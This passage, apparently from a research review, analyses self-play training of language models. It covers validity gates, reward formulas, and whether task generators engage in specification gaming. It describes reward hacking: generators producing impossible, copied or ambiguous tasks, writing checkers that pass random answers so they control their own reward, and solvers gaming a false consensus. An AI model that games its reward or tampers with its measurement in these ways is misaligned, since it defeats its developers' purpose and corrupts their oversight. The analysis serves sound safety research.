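But Pu and colleagues rewarded every generator with 1 − s, which favors unpredictable programs. They didn't test rewards for intermediate solve rates or for improvement. Absolute Zero's reward, for example, gives nothing for a program whose output the solver never predicts correctly, so it might have kept out many ambiguous programs without a gate.

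The reward also made a clear difference in the artificial language. Without a gate, solvers rewarded for matching real outputs scored 50% and 58%, while those rewarded for agreement scored 38% and 18%. Each figure comes from 150 test problems and has a standard error of about 4 points, so 58% is hard to distinguish from the gated runs' 60% to 63%. Pu and colleagues reply that a language without ambiguous outputs has a gate built in. That supports the narrower claim that self-play needs tasks with definite answers, whether a filter or the task format ensures them.

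Even when a validity check works perfectly, the reward still affects which valid tasks a generator produces. Bailey and colleagues rewarded their generator for a theorem only if Lean had accepted a proof of it, yet without a guide, most of its theorems became convoluted strings of alternatives. As Wolf and colleagues trained their generator of coding puzzles, the share of valid tasks rose from 67% to 91%, while sorting and ordering tasks came to dominate the curriculum. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), rejections also fell under a fixed penalty for invalid tasks. Fewer rejections show that a generator has learned to pass the check, but they are no evidence that its tasks have become more useful.

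The gate ensures that tasks are valid, but not that they are useful for learning. In Python, no run learned anything without the gate, but once it was in place, progress depended on whether the generator could keep finding new tasks worth practicing.

### A reward with a gate inside it

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, a separate team from R-Zero's, combine the two in one formula:

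reward = V × (1 − 2|s − ½|)

V is 1 if the task is valid and 0 otherwise, so a broken task earns nothing even at the ideal solve rate. About half of the solver's training tasks come from skills, which are packages of rules, hints, examples and checking programs for one type of task. The generator writes the other half without a skill, so that it can find new types. A skill-based task is valid if it meets three conditions:

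1. It has the required format.
2. It passes the skill's own checking programs.
3. The solver's attempts have a single most common answer, which matches the generator's reference answer.

The third condition reduces the reward for ambiguous questions. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, one of which is the reference. In ten attempts, the reference is the single most common answer only 38% of the time, and the condition lowers the average reward from about 0.75 to 0.25. The reward barely changes for a clear question that the solver gets right half the time, with its mistakes scattered over many answers. However, the condition lowers the reward just as much for a sound question that the solver often gets wrong in the same way, and practice on such questions could be especially valuable.

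The table shows average scores on tool-use benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 60.2 |
| Full system | 66.7 |
| No skills | 64.1 |
| Skills never updated | 64.4 |
| Generator never trained | 64.6 |
| Difficulty measured with the original solver | 63.7 |

The version without skills still filters its tasks, so its 2.6-point deficit reflects the loss of the skills' guidance and checks. None of these versions removes only the gate, so they don't show how much it contributed.

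Filtering alone isn't enough for weaker models that write too few valid tasks. Ministral-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, improved from 20.7 to 63.6 with the full system but only to 20.8 without skills. Huang and colleagues explain that, without skills, it failed to write valid tasks and so had almost nothing to learn from. On logic puzzles, self-play without skills produced too few valid tasks to train a solver at all.

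## Whether this is specification gaming

A generator can fill the curriculum with tasks that pass every validity check but teach the solver little. Determining whether this is specification gaming helps designers choose what to fix. If the objective caused the problem, they should change the objective, but a better one may not help if the cause was the model's habits or the training algorithm.

### The claim in four premises

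To call a case specification gaming by a generator is to claim four things:

1. Training or selection optimized the generator for a stated objective.
2. The tasks in question score well on that objective.
3. The tasks defeat the designers' purpose, which is to improve the solver.
4. Optimization for the objective produced the tasks, rather than something else.

The designers optimized the generator in all the cases below, so the table covers only the other three premises.

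| Case | Do the tasks score well? | Do they defeat the purpose? | Did the objective produce them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible hopping tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renamed theorems | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Either/or theorems | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reworded math questions | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Sorting puzzles | Yes | Not tested | Partly |
| Unpredictable Python programs | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
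| One-line bugs | Probably not | Partly | No |

The hopping robot is the clearest case. Dennis and colleagues let two generators apply equally strong forces to the robot, and only the generator rewarded for the solver's failure made hopping impossible.

For language models, *CompassPlay* has the best evidence that the reward causes the copying, because 96% of theorems were copies under one reward and fewer than 1% were under another. The evidence of harm is weaker, since the solver did no worse with the copies. The evidence on the either/or theorems is similar. Bailey and colleagues produced them by removing only the guide's score from the reward, but the solver proved only slightly fewer targets.

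In R-Zero, Li and colleagues found that the repetition penalty fell while real repetition rose. However, they didn't compare the generator with an untrained one, and wrong labels may explain some of the solver's later decline. The unpredictable Python programs earned the maximum reward and ruined the solver, but Pu and colleagues didn't test an untrained generator without the gate. The original model might have written enough bad programs to ruin the solver without any training.

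The one-line bugs fail the test, since they probably earned little reward and Wei and colleagues largely solved the problem with better instructions.

Several of these answers are a matter of degree, as they are for specification gaming in general. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable and write that they have no objective way to tell the two apart.

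### Habits from before the reward

One objection is that generators write bad tasks because of tendencies they had before reward training. Comparing a trained generator with a frozen one should settle this, but only if the generator has its own weights. In Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL, the generator and solver share weights, so training the solver still changes the generator even when the generator's reward is switched off.

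This limits what we can learn from *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025), which studied Absolute Zero with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The paper tracked entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens a model writes. Entropy is 0.69 if the model gives every token it writes a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if that probability is 0.9.

Entropy fell during training in both models. In the smaller one, it stayed higher when Chae and colleagues switched off the generator's updates. They suggest that training both roles doubles the optimization pressure. The generator's entropy, measured separately, stayed above the solver's in both models.

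Training the generator probably contributes to the loss of randomness, but training the solver also causes some of it. The experiment doesn't show that the generator's particular reward matters, because switching off its updates also reduces the total amount of training. A generator trained on random rewards would have been a useful control. Entropy is also a poor measure of gaming, since a generator could keep writing the same puzzle in unpredictable words.

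Chae and colleagues also checked whether the questions became harder. They took 800 questions from different points in training and had both the original and the trained 7-billion-parameter model attempt each one eight times. Later questions had lower solve rates and drew longer answers, especially from the trained model. A reward for low solve rates should produce this result, but they didn't check whether questions also got harder without that reward.

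When they replaced the reward with one that peaks at a solve rate of one half, as R-Zero's does, entropy hardly changed and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that changing the reward is not enough to improve the system, which fits Wei and colleagues' result for software bugs.

Models trained by self-play did better than the original models when allowed a few attempts at a problem, but the original models did better with many attempts, though that difference was not statistically significant. Self-play also left about 46% of the larger model's weights unchanged, which is less than ordinary reinforcement learning leaves and more than training on worked examples does.

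Chae and colleagues explain the results for many attempts with a proof that applies to the generator too. In their model of training, each update multiplies an output's probability by a weight that depends on its reward:

new probability = old probability × weight / normalizing constant

A reward can't make a generator write a task that had zero probability under the original model. In practice this excludes very few tasks, because language models give almost any text some tiny probability. Chae and colleagues add a limit on how much probability very unlikely outputs can gain in one update, but small gains can compound over many updates.

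In reply to the objection, the formula suggests that habits and rewards work together. Suppose habit makes one task in a thousand a renamed copy, and the reward raises the odds of a copy by 10% with each update. After 73 updates, more than half the tasks are copies.

*CompassPlay*'s results fit this account. Under the solve-rate reward, the share of copies fell below 1%, so the generator must have copied some theorems early on. The same starting model ended up copying almost everything under the cosine reward. The generator and solver had separate weights, as in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, so training the solver can't have directly changed the generator's weights.

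### Loss of variety

Another objection is that reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs less varied whatever the reward is, because each update favors outputs that have already succeeded. Wolf and colleagues' sorting puzzles might then be a side effect of this training rather than specification gaming.

The narrowing seems to depend at least partly on the reward, not on the algorithm alone. Sundaram and colleagues trained generators with the same procedure but two different rewards. Generators rewarded for improving the solver kept nearly all of the original model's variety, while those rewarded for the solve rate lost more than two thirds of it. Li and colleagues also found that their generator's entropy rose from 0.64 to 0.94 during training, while R-Zero's stayed low.

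The objection is partly right about the sorting puzzles. Sorting may have dominated because of a small early lead, and many of the puzzles had the intended difficulty. The designers wanted variety but left it out of the objective. That is a fault in the specification, but the generator didn't need to exploit a loophole to expose it.

### Small harm

The measured harm is sometimes small. Bailey and colleagues' solver did only slightly worse without the guide, and it still did better than with a frozen generator. A critic could say that the generator worked as intended, even though it produced some odd theorems.

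Specification gaming is defined by whether the behavior achieves the intended outcome, and it doesn't require a large loss. A generator can achieve part of that outcome while wasting many of its tasks, so "partial gaming" would be a fair description of the either/or theorems.

Small losses may also grow as the score is pushed higher. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a simple model in which a score is the sum of true value and an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, choosing higher scores does little harm. For example, if value and error are independent and vary equally, a task that scores 3 points above average is worth 1.5 points more than average. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values, value and score become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so pushing the score higher lowers the true value.

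Solve-rate rewards have a maximum, so this result doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows why the average quality of ordinary tasks doesn't reliably predict the quality of the tasks a strong optimizer will find. Sudden declines also occur in the self-play experiments. For example, Pu and colleagues' solver collapsed between leak rates of 20% and 40%.

### Gaming without intention

Standard definitions of specification gaming don't require an intent to deceive, although the word "gaming" suggests cunning. Nobody has shown that these generators have such an intent. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming by the behavior and its outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. This counts as gaming whether or not the arm had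 any idea of what the researchers wanted. The definition by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues mentions intentions, but only those of the developers and users.

Krakovna and colleagues also attribute such behavior to the specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. By that standard, ACCEL's random edits to mazes could produce gaming too, because selection can preserve a loophole that nobody was looking for.

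Awareness still matters for predicting what a generator will do. A generator that knew how its training worked could deliberately look for a strategy like the random test, instead of first having to come across an example by chance.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is often summarized as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can only observe a measure M, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold on M. For task generators, the designers are the regulator, G is a task's usefulness, and M is its score.

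| Type | What goes wrong | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | Random tests that score well by chance |
| Extremal | The link between score and usefulness breaks at extreme scores | Impossible tasks under the failure objective |
| Causal | An action changes the score without changing usefulness | Extra "or" clauses in a theorem |
| Adversarial | Another agent responds to the measure in pursuit of its own goal | Any trained generator, if it counts as an agent |

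**Regressional** effects occur whenever the measure is noisy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this type is the easiest to correct, using Bayes' rule. A designer who knows how noisy a score from eight attempts is can discount high scores accordingly or retest the top tasks. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the effect never disappears completely, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the highest scorers.

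**Extremal** effects are harder to anticipate. Among solvable tasks, a lower solve rate usually means the solver has more to learn, but at a solve rate of zero there may be nothing to learn. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. They distinguish it from cases where a simplified rule becomes less accurate outside the range where people observed it. For example, difficulty may be a reasonable sign that a theorem is useful among those mathematicians write, but a bad sign among theorems with conclusions ten times as long.

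**Causal** effects come from changing the measure directly, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Adding "or" clauses changes a theorem's measured difficulty in this way, and changing the story changes a question's word-based novelty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with language models' answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because they are more informative, but making an answer longer doesn't make it better.

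**Adversarial** effects include what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, after a story about colonial India. The authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In these cases, the regulator changes the agent's goal by adding an incentive:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's measure

The cases are hard to classify mainly because training a generator with a reward looks very much like the setup for a cobra effect, a form of adversarial Goodhart in which an agent games an incentive that someone else set. Nearly every case in this literature is a cobra effect if the generator counts as an agent, but extremal or causal Goodhart if it counts as the designers' tool. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses "adversarial" more narrowly, for a model that actively manipulates the measure, and describes the models of 2022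 as too weak to do so.

The sorting puzzles fit the scheme badly for another reason. One such puzzle may be as useful as its score suggests, but the thousandth is not. This fits the scheme only if M and G measure whole curricula instead of single tasks, but the reward scored each task separately. The one-line bugs don't fit at all, because optimization didn't produce them.

### What changes one level up

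Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of a task's specification, along with the reward. A task generator writes environments, and in some systems the checkers too. Its output is therefore a specification for the solver, so a fault in the generator's objective can produce thousands of faulty objectives for another model.

A generator that writes checkers also controls part of its own measurement, since its reward depends on how often the solver passes them. Krakovna and colleagues use the term reward tampering for cases where an agent manipulates the physical representation of its objective, such as a reward function stored on a computer. A generator that writes a test that passes answers at random can set the solve rate used in its reward formula, though it leaves the formula itself unchanged. A solver that can't edit its checker can't set its solve rate this way.

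When a generator games its objective, the damage also appears later and in a different model, the solver. Each task may look reasonable, and the harm appears only when someone tests the solver on other problems, whereas a solver that games its checker leaves the evidence in its answer. When Pu and colleagues loosened their gate partway through a run, the solver kept pace with the strict run for about 250 more steps. Reading the tasks can reveal some problems sooner. Anyone who looked at Bailey and colleagues' later theorems could have noticed the strings of alternatives while the solver was still proving new targets.

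Meanwhile, the solver's training reward can be very high, as it was in Pu and colleagues' ungated Python runs with an agreement reward. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, bad tasks earned it high reward and so affected its training, because agreement was easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. In this case the solver was gaming its own reward, and the generator supplied the tasks that made it easy.

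The feedback between the two models may also make errors more dangerous. Pu and colleagues compare their results with a theorem about learning from a noisy checker on a fixed set of tasks. It uses Youden's index, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Learning goes backward only if this index falls below zero. Pu and colleagues apply the same index to their gate, which accepts every valid program and a share ε of invalid ones, so that

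J = 1 − ε

The solver collapsed on its main test at ε = 0.4, where J is still 0.6. The paper attributes this to bad tasks that enter the curriculum and shift what the generator writes next. The comparison with the theorem is loose, because the theorem concerns errors in marking answers and the gate makes errors in admitting tasks. The solver also learned from agreement rather than from a checker.

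Finally, the generator's target changes as the solver learns. A model can exploit a flaw in a fixed checker until someone repairs it, but most tasks stop earning the generator reward once the solver masters them. This rules out some worthless tasks, such as copies of a problem the solver now finds easy, but not the random test or ever-longer multiplications.

### Do the repairs ever end?

Every repair adds another specification, such as a guide's scoring rubric, a probe's training labels, a novelty measure's definition of distance, or a gate's list of conditions. Each can differ from what the designers want, and a generator trained against it may exploit the difference. For example, when Wolf and colleagues trained a generator against only their new probe, the generator switched from sorting puzzles to very easy text puzzles.

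The guide in Self-Guided Self-Play held up longer, but its 200 rounds were a weaker test than that number suggests. The generator's guide scores started high and stayed high, so most of the increase in its reward came from the solve-rate score. Fooling the guide could have added little reward, and the guide's rubric already covered the most obvious faults.

Formal verification can end the regress for one part of the specification. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) applies self-play to verified programming in Rust, where software checks a proof that each program meets its formal requirements. The paper calls this a "sound, non-exploitable training signal." That reasonably describes how the system marks solutions, apart from possible bugs in the verifier. But verification doesn't make the generated problems useful, and the paper found that the system also needed varied problems of suitable difficulty.

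For usefulness, the regress stops only when the measurement comes from outside the loop. Designers can show the generator outside material, as Bailey and colleagues did with their target theorems and Wei and colleagues did with real code. This gives the generator a better starting point, but the generator can still drift away from the material or copy it. Designers can also use outside problems to measure the solver's improvement, as Sundaram and colleagues did. The generator can't change those problems or their answers, so it can reliably raise its score only by making the solver better at them.

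The choice of problems is still a specification, and a narrow set would reward narrow practice. *CompassPlay*'s coding experiment used only 32 mathematics problems as its reference. But people can inspect a fixed set, which is easier than anticipating every task a generator might write. They still have to replace the problems as the solver masters them, so outside grounding reduces, but does not eliminate, the human work that generators were supposed to save.
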